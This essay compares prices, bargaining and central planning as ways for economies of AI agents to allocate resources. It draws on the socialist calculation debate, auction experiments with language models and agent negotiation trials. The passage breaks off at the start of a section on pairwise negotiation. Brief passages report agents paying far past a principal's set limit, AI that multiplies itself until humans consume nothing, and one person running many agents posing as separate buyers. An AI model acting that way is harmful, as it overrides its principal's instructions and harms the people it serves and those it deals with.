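# Would economies of AI agents run on prices, bargaining or central planning?

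## Three ways to coordinate, and the old debate about them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and can act, for example by making offers or payments, with little human direction. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Agents with different principals can compete for the same thing, such as a second-hand bicycle or an hour on a fast processor, so there has to be some way to decide who gets it. Economists have argued since 1920 over whether anything but market prices can decide this for a whole human economy, and with the spread of AI agents, the same question now applies to them.

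AI agents that can trade on their own are recent. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point to two OpenAI releases from 2025: Operator, which uses a web browser by typing, clicking and scrolling, and Codex, which carries out multi-step software tasks. As an example of what developers are aiming for, they quote an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, which an agent could hardly do without buying and selling.

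Agents already do some trading of this kind. Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes a trial in which 69 of the company's employees each had a $100 budget and let agents running on its Claude models buy and sell their belongings for them. No human approved the deals while the trial ran, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*. The agents traded a snowboard, a folding bicycle, dog-sitting and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. The trial had four parallel runs, and people handed over the goods from only one of them. In June 2026 Mastercard launched a service that lets agents complete transactions among themselves, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026). Roberts (2026) reported in October, in *AI agents are shopping like never before*, that Mastercard's head of product saw the sudden arrival of personal agents such as Meta's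 Muse as a "turning point".

Other allocation decisions are hidden from customers. A company that runs many agents has a limited number of processors and must decide whose job gets the next hour of computing time. Large jobs often go to an orchestrator, an agent that divides the work and assigns the parts to other agents.

These arrangements differ in who decides. Under the price mechanism, each agent decides what to buy and sell based on prices that respond to supply and demand. For example, an agent might rent processor time at the going hourly rate. Under bargaining, agents negotiate the terms of each exchange directly, as the Claude agents did over the snowboard. Under central planning, a single planner collects information and assigns resources and tasks. The planner may be a government, or an orchestrator running a very small economy.

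The word "planning" is slightly misleading, because shoppers and shopkeepers plan too. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) wrote that everyone agrees planning must happen, and that the dispute is over whether one authority plans for the whole system or many people each plan for themselves.

### A century of argument

In the first decade of the twentieth century, before the debate began, the economists Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone showed that the best allocation in a socialist economy and the equilibrium of a perfectly competitive market satisfy the same equations. Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, begin what they call the standard history with this result. In theory, then, a planner could reach the same allocation as a market, though whether it could do so in practice was a separate question.

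Kiesling's *AI and Economic Calculation* begins the story in Vienna after the First World War, where the economist Otto Neurath argued that wartime experience had proved planning feasible and that money might become unnecessary. Ludwig von Mises disagreed in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). He reasoned that if the state owns every machine and raw material, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no prices. Without prices, planners cannot tell whether to harness a river for electricity or extend a coal mine. He did allow that the head of a household can manage without prices, and that citizens under socialism could still swap cigars for cigarettes at a going rate.

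The Polish economist Oskar Lange agreed that planners need prices but argued that they could get them without a market in machines and materials. In *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936), he proposed that a planning board set the prices itself and correct them by trial and error. He credited Mises with forcing socialists to face the problem.

Friedrich Hayek, who had taken Mises's side in the 1930s, shifted the debate in 1945 to how information is distributed. The relevant information is scattered among millions of people, and he thought much of it could never reach a central office. He wrote that the problem would be "purely one of logic" for someone who already had all of it.

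Lange had promised an answer to an earlier article of Hayek's in the autumn of 1940, but he answered the argument only a quarter of a century later, according to Kowalik's *Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic Operation of a Socialist Society* (1987). By 1945 his views had changed so much that he declined to revise his own book on the subject. Kowalik thinks he was moving towards support for a mixed economy with a working market. Lange eventually replied in a 1967 essay, *The Computer and the Market*. He said that if he were writing again, he would ask his critics "so what's the trouble?" and put the equations on an electronic computer, which would solve them in less than a second. He still kept the market for consumer goods, and he conceded that some economic processes would be too complex for any computer.

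Opinion on who won the debate has changed more than once. The early post-war histories concluded that Lange had won. In 1985 the economist Don Lavoie argued that the two sides had been addressing different problems. Lange was analysing a static economy, while Mises and Hayek were concerned with one that never stops changing. Five years later Robert Heilbroner, a leading American socialist intellectual, wrote in *The New Yorker* that Mises had been right. Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024), who recount this history in *The Socialist Calculation Debate* as firm partisans of Mises, report that scholars have been reexamining the question since 2010. They attribute this partly to the 2008 financial crisis and partly to the growth of computing power.

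The liveliest part of the current debate is about computing power. Cottrell and Cockshott argued in 1993 that computers then available in the West could already do the calculations a socialist plan requires, given well-chosen algorithms. Kiesling, writing after a Santa Fe Institute workshop on the subject, replies that this confuses computation with calculation, because a machine can process data about what people chose, but people must still judge what is worth giving up for what. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) treats the debate as having had an algorithmic structure from the start, which researchers can therefore simulate.

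Everyone in the original debate pictured people as the buyers, sellers and managers, with any computer at the centre. In an economy of AI agents, software fills those roles too. That could help a planner, who might read an agent's estimates directly from a file, where a factory manager would have needed a month to write them up. It could equally help markets and bargaining, since software can watch prices or haggle all night at little cost. So the old arguments apply only in part, and a small example makes it easier to see which parts still hold.

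### Five hours, three agents

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, have a use for five GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of a GPU, the type of chip on which most large AI models run. The table gives the dollar value of each successive hour to each agent's principal.

| Agent | 1st hour | 2nd hour | 3rd hour | 4th hour | 5th hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
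| C | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The numbers fall from left to right because an agent puts its first hour to the most urgent use.

The first method is to set a price. At $6.50 an hour, A buys four hours, since the fourth is worth $7 to it and the fifth only $6. B buys one and C buys none. Together they buy all five available hours, so $6.50 is a clearing price, meaning that the quantity wanted equals the quantity available. Any other price between $6 and $7 would also work. At $5.50, A would want five hours and B two, which is two more than exist. At $7.50, A would want three and B one, leaving one hour unused. With four hours going to A and one to B, the total value is $42, made up of 10 + 9 + 8 + 7 for A and 8 for B.

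A planner who can see the whole table only has to pick its five largest numbers. These are the same five as before, so A again gets four hours and B gets one. The planner quotes no price, but the plan implies a shadow price for an hour. The shadow price of a scarce resource is the amount by which a plan's total value would rise with one more unit of it. Here a sixth hour would add $6 to the total, whether it went to A or to B, while losing one of the five would reduce it by $7. The two figures differ because hours are allocated whole, and any number from 6 to 7 can serve as the shadow price. This is the same as the clearing-price range because, in both cases, the lower limit is the value of the best use that goes without an hour and the upper limit is the value of the least valuable use that gets one.

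Bargaining must start with someone owning the hours, because agents can sell only what they own. If C owns all five hours, they are worth 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = $15 to it. The hour C values least is worth $1 to C and $10 to A, so any payment between those figures leaves both better off. The sale creates $9 of gains from trade, the value that arises when a good moves to someone who values it more. Four further sales, three to A and one to B, add gains of $7, $5, $4 and $2. The gains total $27, which raises the value of the five hours from $15 to $42.

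The order of the deals does not affect that total, provided the agents keep trading until no pair can gain. Suppose B moves fast and buys two of C's hours, leaving three for A. The total is then $41. But B's second hour is worth $6 to B and would be worth $7 to A as a fourth hour, so B can resell it to A at a profit, which raises the total to $42. If no agent values a later hour more than an earlier one, then once no pair can gain by moving an hour, no other division of the hours would raise the total.

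A and B get the same hours in every case, but the amount C receives varies. If C sells all five hours at $6.50 each, it receives $32.50 and is $17.50 better off than if it had kept them, while A gains $8 and B gains $1.50. If the agents haggle over each hour separately, C might receive anything from $15 to $42. A planner might requisition the hours and pay C nothing.

This agreement does not depend on the particular numbers. Hadfield and Koh use the welfare theorems of Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu as their benchmark. The first theorem guarantees that a competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without somebody else losing. Hayek opposed central planning, but he conceded that one mind with all the information might conceivably have found the same solution that prices produce.

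So the example as it stands favours none of the three. It assumes full information, honest agents and free communication, and the dispute is about what happens when one of these is missing. If the planner wrongly believes that B's first hour is worth $5, A gets all five hours and the total falls to 40. If A, facing a market price, acts as if it had no use for a fourth hour, the clearing price drops to between $5 and $6, B buys a second hour, and the total is 41. At $5.50, A gains $10.50, compared with $8 when it bought honestly at $6.50. Bargaining suffers most when agents cannot find each other. If C can reach B but not A, C sells three hours, keeps two, and the total is 27. Economists group such obstacles under transaction costs, the costs of finding a partner, agreeing terms and enforcing them.

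Each of the three mechanisms can also fail in the ways typical of the other two. A planner can be lied to as well as lack information, and a bargainer can bluff. How often each mechanism fails, and how badly, depends on the actual agents and can't be worked out from a table of values.

### Which would prevail, and which would be best

People who ask how an economy of AI agents would run are often asking both which mechanism would prevail if companies kept deploying agents as they saw fit and which would be best for people. The answers could easily differ. A company that runs its own agents can put a planner in charge of them just because it is convenient. When agents work for thousands of unrelated principals, they have no common boss who could appoint a planner, even if one would serve everyone better.

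Even if markets prevail among AI agents, people may not benefit. In a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes, which Hadfield and Koh summarise, AI can produce either goods for humans or more copies of itself. Some machines tend to multiply faster than the rest, and buyers cannot perfectly tell them from machines that work as intended. In every stable equilibrium, the fast multipliers take over until all economic activity consists of AI producing AI and humans consume nothing, though the economy runs on prices throughout. This result is theoretical and depends heavily on the assumption about what buyers can detect.

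Even the figure of 42 should be used carefully as a measure of what is good for people, because it counts a dollar the same whoever has it. Cottrell and Cockshott ask whether luxury cars are a better use of resources than simple housing merely because they are more profitable. A's hours might be worth $10 because A trades shares for a rich client, and C's only $5 because C keeps records for a poor clinic. All three mechanisms, working perfectly, would leave the clinic without any hours. A planner could give the clinic's need more weight, or a government could give the clinic money to bid with, but either would mean deciding whose wants should count, which the table doesn't show.

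The values in the table may also misrepresent what the principals want. Hadfield and Koh stress that nobody can fully specify a person's preferences to an agent, so the agent's choices will differ from what the person wanted. In a large market, these errors need not distort prices if they are independent and average out to zero. But agents built on the same model may well err in the same direction, and then a price of $6.50 would clear the market without reflecting what the hours were worth to the principals.

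## The case for prices

The uses of GPU-hours in the example were easy to compare because the table gave each one a value in dollars. Mises built his case for prices on the question of where such values come from for machines and raw materials, which people want only for what they help to make. He thought consumer goods posed no great problem, since even a socialist administration would know that 1,000 hectolitres of wine are better than 800 and could decide whether it preferred wine or oil. But it would then have trouble finding the least wasteful way to make the wine.

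His example was a proposed railway. It would make some goods cheaper to transport, but building it would use up iron, coal, machines and labour. Working out whether the savings outweigh the costs means adding tonnes of iron to hours of work, which have no physical unit in common. A market lets people compare them in money. Other firms want the iron too, and each will pay up to what it could earn with it, so the price roughly reflects what the iron could produce elsewhere. If the railway cannot cover its costs at those prices, other people have better uses for the materials.

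An orchestrator has the same problem if it can produce a report either with ten GPU-hours and a cheap database or with two GPU-hours and an expensive one. Today it can add up the bills. This is consistent with Mises's argument, since he had already noticed that state-owned enterprises could keep meaningful accounts and attributed this to the private economy around them. He also conceded that an economy in which nothing changed could manage without calculation by repeating what had worked before.

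Mises overstated his conclusion when he called rational production impossible without market prices. A planner who knew every value could use shadow prices as the common unit instead. But the planner would need that data, and Hayek's argument was about how hard it is to collect.

### Tin

Hayek asked his readers to imagine that tin has become scarcer, either because someone has found a new use for it or because a source of supply has gone. Users of tin don't need to know which. They see a higher price and use less, and some switch to substitutes, which then become scarcer too. The adjustment spreads to the substitutes for those substitutes and to everything made of tin, though only a few people may know how it began.

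The same thing happens on a small scale if a chip fails and one of the five GPU-hours is lost. The price rises above $7 and A gives up its fourth hour, which a planner with the whole table would also have cut. But A needed to know only the new price and its own values, not that B existed.

Hayek called this the price system's "economy of knowledge", and compared producers to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials. He admitted that the adjustments are never perfect and that the system works less well when prices are rigid. He also thought that a single mind running a small economy would need numbers like prices, since otherwise it would have to rework the whole plan after every little change. He later made a bolder claim, which the tin example does not depend on, that competition brings out facts nobody knew beforehand.

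### Counting the messages

Hayek argued, but did not prove, that markets need less information than the alternatives. The economist Leonid Hurwicz, who had studied with him in London, framed the claim in a way that let others prove it. In Hurwicz's framework, each agent at first knows only its own preferences and possessions. The agents exchange messages, and a fixed rule turns the final messages into an allocation. Markets and central planning both fit this description, so economists can compare how long the messages must be in each.

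In *How Much Information Do Markets Require?*, Albrecht (2023) works through a case with six traders. Three buyers value a good at $3, $2 and $1, and three sellers have costs of $0, $1 and $2. An all-knowing outsider announces a price of $1.50 and says who should trade. Each trader checks only their own part of the announcement. The buyers at $3 and $2 and the sellers at $0 and $1 gain from trading at that price, and the other two would lose, so everyone accepts, which confirms that the outsider was right. The announcement takes six numbers, which are the price and the amounts that five of the traders buy or sell. The sixth trader's amount follows from the others because the total bought must equal the total sold.

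For n agents and L goods, it takes n(L − 1) numbers to specify all the prices and trades. One good serves as the unit of account, which leaves L − 1 prices. An agent's trades in L − 1 goods determine its trade in the remaining one, because its purchases must cost as much as its sales bring in. Likewise, the trades of all but one agent determine the last agent's trades. That leaves (n − 1)(L − 1) trades, which with the L − 1 prices add up to n(L − 1). With 1,000 agents and 100 goods, there are 99 prices and 98,901 trades, or 99,000 numbers.

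Mount and Reiter (1974), in *The Informational Size of Message Spaces*, proved that no mechanism in this class can reliably reach efficient allocations while communicating fewer numbers than a competitive market does. Jordan (1982), in *The Competitive Allocation Process Is Informationally Efficient Uniquely*, showed that, under some technical conditions, the competitive market is the only mechanism of that size that is efficient and leaves nobody worse off than before trading. *The Unique Informational Efficiency of the Competitive Mechanism* (2004) extends the result about minimum communication from pure exchange to economies with production.

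How much communication a market saves depends on how complicated the agents' preferences are. The proofs use a very simple kind, called Cobb-Douglas, in which one weight per good describes everything an agent wants. To report in full to a planner, each agent would send 100 numbers for what it owns and 99 for its relative weights. For 1,000 agents, that is 199,000 numbers, about twice the 99,000 a market needs. More complicated preferences could take arbitrarily many numbers to describe, but the market would still need only 99,000.

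But a planner could avoid full reporting by using another rule Jordan analyses, which maximises a measure of total welfare while leaving nobody worse off. This rule requires nL numbers, or 100,000 in the worked case, about one percent more than the market requires. The difference is small because the rule also works through shadow prices. The theorem is therefore a strong argument for using prices as messages, but a much weaker one against a planner who uses them.

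Albrecht points out that a market needs the least information however fast computers are. But faster computers make the difference matter less. An extra 100,000 figures would have been a serious burden for a planning office that used paper forms, but for AI agents they are a small file. The theorem matters most where an agent's preferences are too complicated to write down at all.

The result also requires convex preferences, meaning that if an agent likes two bundles of goods equally, it must like any mixture of them at least as much. There must be no externalities, which are effects on people who take no part in a trade. The messages must also vary smoothly with the agents' circumstances, because otherwise a single number with endless digits could encode everything. Walker shows in *On the informational size of message spaces* that the result holds under only some definitions of informational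 efficiency, including the one he finds most appealing.

As Segal explains in *Communication in Economic Mechanisms* (2006), the theorem also counts only the numbers needed to confirm that an allocation is efficient. Finding that allocation may take many rounds of price changes, and real markets have no all-knowing outsider to announce it. The count assumes, too, that agents respond sincerely. Reiter and Reichelstein showed in *Game Forms with Minimal Message Spaces* (1988) that mechanisms generally need longer messages when each agent chooses its messages in its own interest.

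### Why money helps

Prices do not strictly require money, since people could quote an exchange rate between apples and chickens. But barter is difficult because the person who has what a trader wants may not want what the trader offers, a problem economists call the coincidence of wants. Imas and Krishnan, who have also tested barter and money with language models, give the example of an apple farmer who wants chickens from a neighbour who wants an electric toothbrush. The farmer must first find somebody who has a spare toothbrush and wants apples.

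An agent that barters must find another that has what it wants and wants what it has, which gets harder as the number of goods grows. Suppose each agent holds one of ten goods at random and wants one of the other nine. A stranger has a 1 in 10 chance of holding the good an agent wants, and a stranger who holds it has a 1 in 9 chance of wanting the agent's good in return, so about 1 stranger in 90 can make the trade. With 100 goods, it is 1 in 9,900. If everyone accepts money, the stranger only has to hold the right good, so the chance with 100 goods is 1 in 100.

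Guthmann and Albrecht (2025), in *Market Microstructure and Informational Complexity*, study a related problem, in which traders search for partners at random and bargain when they meet. As the number of trader types grows, the information this requires rises without limit relative to what a competitive market requires. Market-makers, who stand ready to buy from and sell to anyone, prevent this growth. Software can search much faster than people, but in this model faster search only postpones the problem, because the gap keeps growing with the number of types.

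Money is one of several ways around the difficulty. Ostroy and Starr modelled traders who meet in pairs, have a limited number of meetings and must give equal value for whatever they receive. A central procedure can always bring them to the market equilibrium. A decentralised procedure can do the same if the traders use money, but without money every such procedure fails in some economies. To be sure of reaching equilibrium, then, agents in this model need either money or a central coordinator.

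*Money as Minimal Complexity* (Dubey, Sahi and Shubik, 2015) compares ways of organising exchange by how long a swap takes and how much information is needed to work out its rate. With more than three goods, only three arrangements are not beaten on both counts by any other. In the first, every good trades directly for every other, which for 100 goods means 4,950 pairs. In the second, the goods form a ring and each trades only for the next, so a swap could take 99 steps. In the third, one good serves as money and each of the others trades only for it, so there are 99 markets and no swap takes more than two steps. People could never keep track of 4,950 exchange rates while shopping, but software could, so AI agents may need money less than people do, though they would still trade at prices.

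### Markets for computer time

Computer scientists have applied the case for prices to computing since at least the 1960s. In *A Futures Market in Computer Time* (1968), Ivan Sutherland described an auction at Harvard in which people bid for hours on a shared computer. In *Markets and Computation* (1988), Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed "agoric systems", named after the Greek word for a marketplace, in which programs would buy processor time, storage and services from one another. Programmers could improve one part of such a system without understanding the rest.

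Other researchers have used markets to decide which program should act next. John Holland's "bucket brigade" of 1985 had each part of a system pay the part that acted before it. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models. Agents bid for an unfinished task. The highest bidder pays its bid to the current holder, does some work on the task, and auctions it again. The agent that finishes the task collects the reward.

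Suppose a correct answer earns $1 and an agent can write it for 5 cents once it has the facts. The nearly finished task is worth up to 95 cents to that agent. An agent that gathers the facts can therefore expect to sell them for close to that, and can pay for earlier work out of the proceeds. Nobody has to decide how much each contributor deserves. An agent that wins by bidding the full value makes no profit, so each agent learns to bid only a fraction of it. In the most successful version, it lowers the fraction after winning and raises it after losing. A small program attached to each agent does this learning, and the language model does not change.

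Gemp and colleagues tested the system on questions about 1,000 invented business and scientific scandals, so that no model could answer from memory. The evidence was in four archives. Two agents with different search styles competed to search each archive, and another agent wrote the answer. The researchers compared this market with a single model that chose which archive to search next.

| Method | Correct answers | Cost per question |
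|---|---|---|
| One cheap model | 48.4% | 0.035 cents |
| Market of agents using the cheap model | 73.4% | 0.102 cents |
| One stronger model | 78.8% | 1.060 cents |

The stronger model's accuracy was 30.4 percentage points higher than the cheap model's. The market improved on the cheap model by 25 points, or 82% of that difference, for about a tenth of the stronger model's cost.

It is hard to tell how much of this gain came from prices, because the agents also had a good deal of central guidance that the single models lacked. Before each auction, a central "assessor" model reads the work so far and rates every agent's usefulness from 0 to 10, and the agents base their bids on these ratings. The assessor is instructed to give the writing agent 0 or 1 until the facts have been gathered. The result also depends on how the agents learn to bid. With another standard learning method, the market's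 success rate fell to 40%, below that of the cheap model alone.

A test on olympiad-level mathematics was a closer comparison because it included an orchestrator that decided whether a solution needed more work. The auction got 74.8% of the problems right and the orchestrator 72.6%, with a similar amount of revision. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, the market scored about the same as the cheap model (85.0% against 84.8%) but cost about eight times as much. So auctions can coordinate language models well, but they aren't always worth what they cost to run.

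### Where prices go wrong

Prices leave out whatever nobody trades. If an agent floods a website with requests and slows it down for everyone else, the agent's costs do not rise. Mount and Reiter cite an example of Hurwicz's in which reaching an efficient outcome with an externality takes more numbers than a market uses. The usual reply is to add the missing price, for example by taxing pollution or charging for each request. That works if someone can estimate the harm, but no trade reveals it, so an authority has to estimate it some other way.

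Mises gave the example of a waterworks that would spoil a waterfall. The accounts would include the lost beauty only if fewer tourists came. He did not think this mattered much, because people value beauty directly and can weigh it against the money. An AI agent that compares costs for its principal may not consider beauty unless someone has told it to.

Indivisible goods cause a more technical failure. Suppose two GPU-hours are for sale. One agent would pay $10 for both but nothing for just one. Another wants one hour and would pay $6. Below $5 an hour, they want three hours between them. Between $5 and $6, only the second agent buys, and one hour is left over. At exactly $5, the first agent is indifferent between buying two hours and none, so total demand is either three hours or one. No hourly price clears the market, even though the most valuable use of the hours is to give both to the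 first agent.

A seller can avoid this problem by pricing bundles, say $8 for the pair and $7 for a single hour, so that both hours go to the agent that needs them. Segal reports that prices in this broader sense are unavoidable in many such problems, because any method that finds the right allocation must also reveal them in some form. But each additional item doubles the number of possible bundles, and thirty different items can form more than a billion. Participants may then lose the advantage Hayek admired in prices, which is how little each of them needs to know.

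A market also needs competition. When Gemp and colleagues tried their auction on a chain of translations with only one agent for each step, buyers without rivals learned to bid almost nothing. The agents that had done the earlier work could not cover their costs and went bankrupt, and the market collapsed. Having two agents at each step prevented the collapse under two of the four bidding methods, and having four prevented it under all of them.

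Such rivals may be slow to appear precisely where one company has a much better model, although defenders of markets would say that high profits attract them. Gemp and colleagues note that an agent's owner has no reason to copy it and cut into their own profits, and will try to stop others from copying it. Having many sellers is not always enough either, since they can fix prices together.

The oldest complaint about prices is that they allocate goods by wealth rather than need, as when the clinic could not outbid a share trader for GPU-hours. Defenders of prices answer with the second welfare theorem, which Jordan also discusses. Under the usual conditions, a market can reach any efficient allocation if someone first redistributes wealth suitably. On this view, the clinic's poverty is no reason to interfere with the price of GPU-hours.

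Countries with market economies redistribute income to very different degrees. *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026) compares them by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it. In 2019, the coefficient before taxes and transfers was 0.505 in the United States and 0.512 in Finland. After taxes and transfers, it was 0.395 in the United States and 0.273 in Finland. Differences in pensions and employment account for part of the similarity before taxes and transfers, but the figures after them show that a market economy can be much more equal than the American one. Achieving this requires a government that is willing to tax, and in an economy of AI agents it would have to tax the agents' principals.

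## The case for direct bargaining

The usual remedy for an agent that floods a website with requests is to charge for them, which means somebody has to estimate the harm. In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase described an alternative in which the two sides make a deal. The website's owner already knows what the traffic costs, and the agent's principal knows what it is worth.

Suppose a research firm's agent copies a small shop's online catalogue every day. Copying during business hours gives the firm fresher data but slows the site and drives customers away, while copying at night does little harm.

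| When the agent copies | Gain to the firm | Cost to the shop | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| By day | $60 | $100 | −$40 |
| By night | $50 | $10 | $40 |
| Never | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the shop has the right to refuse, the firm can buy permission to copy at night for anything between $10 and $50. If the firm has the right to copy whenever it likes, the shop can pay it to switch from day to night. Switching costs the firm $10 and saves the shop $90, so any payment between $10 and $90 benefits both. Who holds the right determines who pays whom, but the agent copies at night in both cases. By the Coase theorem, the parties reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the right, provided that bargaining is free and the law is clear about who holds it.

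Now suppose negotiating costs $100 in staff time and legal fees. No deal is worth that much, so the shop blocks the agent if the shop holds the right, and otherwise the agent copies by day. If negotiating costs $60, the two sides will bargain when the firm holds the right, because there is $80 to gain, but not when the shop holds it, because there is only $40. If negotiating costs five cents, they will bargain whoever holds the right.

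Krier notes in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that Coase meant costless bargaining as a benchmark and knew that real bargaining is expensive. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, adds that who holds the rights at the start can affect the outcome even when bargaining is free. A poor farmer may sell a factory the right to pollute because the farmer needs cash now. People also tend to demand more to give up a right than they would have paid to acquire it. These effects matter little when a firm and a shop haggle over $50, but they could matter to a family deciding whether to put up with fumes.

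### Posted prices as a shortcut

Where haggling takes a lot of time and effort, a posted price avoids it, but it can also prevent worthwhile trades. Suppose a shop without competitors can buy lamps for $20 each, and three customers value a lamp at $90, $50 and $30. If it must charge everyone the same price, it earns the most at $90, selling one lamp for a profit of $70. At $50 it would sell two and earn $60, and at $30 it would sell three and earn $30. But at $90, two customers go without lamps that they value above cost, and $40 of possible gains from trade is lost. By negotiating with each customer separately, the shop could sell all three lamps, and the gains would total $110, though a shop that guessed each customer's limit could take nearly all of that.

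In a competitive market, a clearing price already captures all the gains from trade, so bargaining can't add any. But bargaining can help when goods are indivisible, because an agent that needs two GPU-hours together can make an offer for the pair.

Most online purchases are still at fixed prices, according to Practical Ecommerce, though people haggle on eBay, Facebook Marketplace and Craigslist. Fixed prices may be a shortcut, used because haggling over an ordinary purchase takes more time than it is worth. AI agents could make haggling worthwhile. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues note in *The Coasean Singularity?* that classic models of bargaining assume people are impatient, whereas an agent is limited by computing power. In January 2026, an agent could have started negotiating with many landlords at once for a holiday rental in the summer of 2027.

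### Which costs fall and which remain

Shahidi and colleagues think AI agents could cut transaction costs sharply, because software can learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that people keep to them very cheaply. An agent can also ask questions that a person might find awkward, such as asking about maternity leave for a job applicant. The "Coasean singularity" of their title is the prospect that such savings will transform markets, though they call the net effect on people's welfare an empirical question. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, writes that AI is already "collapsing" these costs.

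Krier takes the idea furthest. He imagines a parent whose child has asthma and whose agent asks diesel trucks for a fee to enter the street. Each truck's agent either pays or finds another route. If a neighbour in labour has to get to hospital, the other residents' agents waive their fees. Krier suggests that a negotiation that costs $10,000 in legal fees today might one day cost pennies. That is a guess, but many more deals would become worthwhile even if the cost fell much less.

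Easier negotiation would not remove every obstacle to bargaining. Somebody has to decide whether residents have a right to clean air or trucks have a right to use the street, and Krier leaves this to the courts and democratic politics. If a trucking company refuses to pay, a court may have to force it to. For small sums, an escrow service could hold the money until both sides have done their part. Claims also need checking, since many drivers will falsely report emergencies if emergency trips are free.

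An agent must also know what its principal wants. Shahidi and colleagues compare selling a house, where the owner mostly cares about price and speed, with buying one, where dozens of things matter. And an agent can bargain only with parties that give it access. Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) reported in November that some retailers, including Amazon, block shopping agents.

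Making negotiation easier also creates new problems. When a job application took an evening to write, it showed the employer that the applicant was serious. If an agent can write a thousand, employers receive far more applications and learn less from each. One person could also run a hundred agents posing as different buyers. Sellers may respond to well-informed agents by making their prices harder to compare.

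Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by making some actions expensive again, for example by charging for each post. They also describe a service from the internet company Cloudflare that lets website owners charge agents for copying their pages. The shop in the example could use it to post a price and settle its dispute with the firm without negotiating.

### Haggling over real belongings

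In December 2025, Project Deal tested whether agents could haggle over real goods without supervision. Claude first spent less than ten minutes interviewing each of the 69 participants about what they wanted to sell or buy and how their agent should bargain. The agents then negotiated in ordinary language, with no set procedure, in a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. In the run that counted, they listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

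The other three runs let Anthropic compare models. In the real run and one other, all the agents used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the remaining two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants with Opus completed about two more deals each than those with Haiku. For the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed run and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bicycle when Haiku was selling and $65 when Opus was.

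Across all four runs, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did, and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12, but Anthropic warns that they may be overestimates if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

The participants did not seem to notice. They rated each deal's fairness from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides, and the average was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku did, a split that could easily be due to chance. A larger survey might have found a clearer preference. But these people could compare the results of all four runs, while customers in an ordinary market would see only one.

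Participants also could not make up for a weaker model with better instructions. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on how much it sold or on the prices it got. A follow-up trial, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), likewise found that the model mattered more than the instructions.

Still, most of the volunteers said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. The agents made mistakes a person would not, such as buying one man a snowboard identical to the one he owned. The trial also could not measure how many good deals the agents missed, because nobody knew exactly what each item was worth to each person.

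### Fifteen thousand simulated negotiations

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues at Yale and Tsinghua universities could count the missed deals because they set each buyer's maximum price and each seller's minimum themselves. They had five models from 2025 negotiate over 600 listings. Each model played both buyer and seller against every other model and against a copy of itself, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. A deal could benefit both sides in 400 of the listings, where the buyer's maximum was above the seller's minimum, but not in the other 200. Each agent knew only its own limit but could look up the item's past prices, and the two had at most ten rounds to agree.

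When a deal could benefit both sides, the agents reached one about 94% of the time, averaged across the models. They accepted a price beyond their own limit in fewer than 1% of these cases. They had instructions to check every offer against that limit, and agents may be less careful without such a rule. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a study in which a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone, but the buyer's agent agreed to pay $900.

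The models divided the gains unevenly. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $100 for a bicycle and the seller would accept as little as $60, leaving $40 to divide. When OpenAI's o3 sold to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, it took 88.4% of the gains on average, which here would mean a price of about $95. When o3 bought from DeepSeek-V3, it kept 61.8%, which would mean a price of about $75. The price of the bicycle could therefore vary by about $20 depending on which models the buyer and seller used.

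As a seller, o3 typically opened at about three times its minimum price, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then lowered its price quickly enough to close the deal. It took the largest share of the gains and also completed the most deals, both as buyer and as seller. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer. It kept the smallest share of the gains, 24.3%, and also missed the most worthwhile deals, about one in seven.

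Walsh reports in an article for MIT's business school that in a tournament organised by MIT researchers, aggressive agents sometimes won good terms but reached deadlock more often, and warmth was associated with better results. This need not contradict o3's results, because o3 was aggressive mainly in its opening offers as a seller. An agent that refused to make concessions afterwards might well have done worse.

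Hard bargaining sometimes led to trades that should not have happened. When no price could suit both sides, GPT-4.1 sold to o3 at a loss 11.5% of the time. Each such sale reduced total value because it moved the item from a seller who valued it more to a buyer who valued it less.

The division of the gains does not directly affect efficiency, since the $20 that one principal loses on the bicycle goes to the other. But if a better agent wins $20, both sides have a reason to pay for one, and much of their spending will cancel out. Shahidi and colleagues note that the cost of agents could rise with the stakes if extra computing power improves results, though they expect diminishing returns. Krier compares agents to phones, where a billionaire's is no better than anyone else's, and proposes vouchers for people who cannot afford a good agent. Vouchers would help only if they bought an agent about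 as good as the other side's.

### Too many pairs

The agents at Yale negotiated one pair at a time. A market of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is 45 for ten agents and 499,500 for a thousand.

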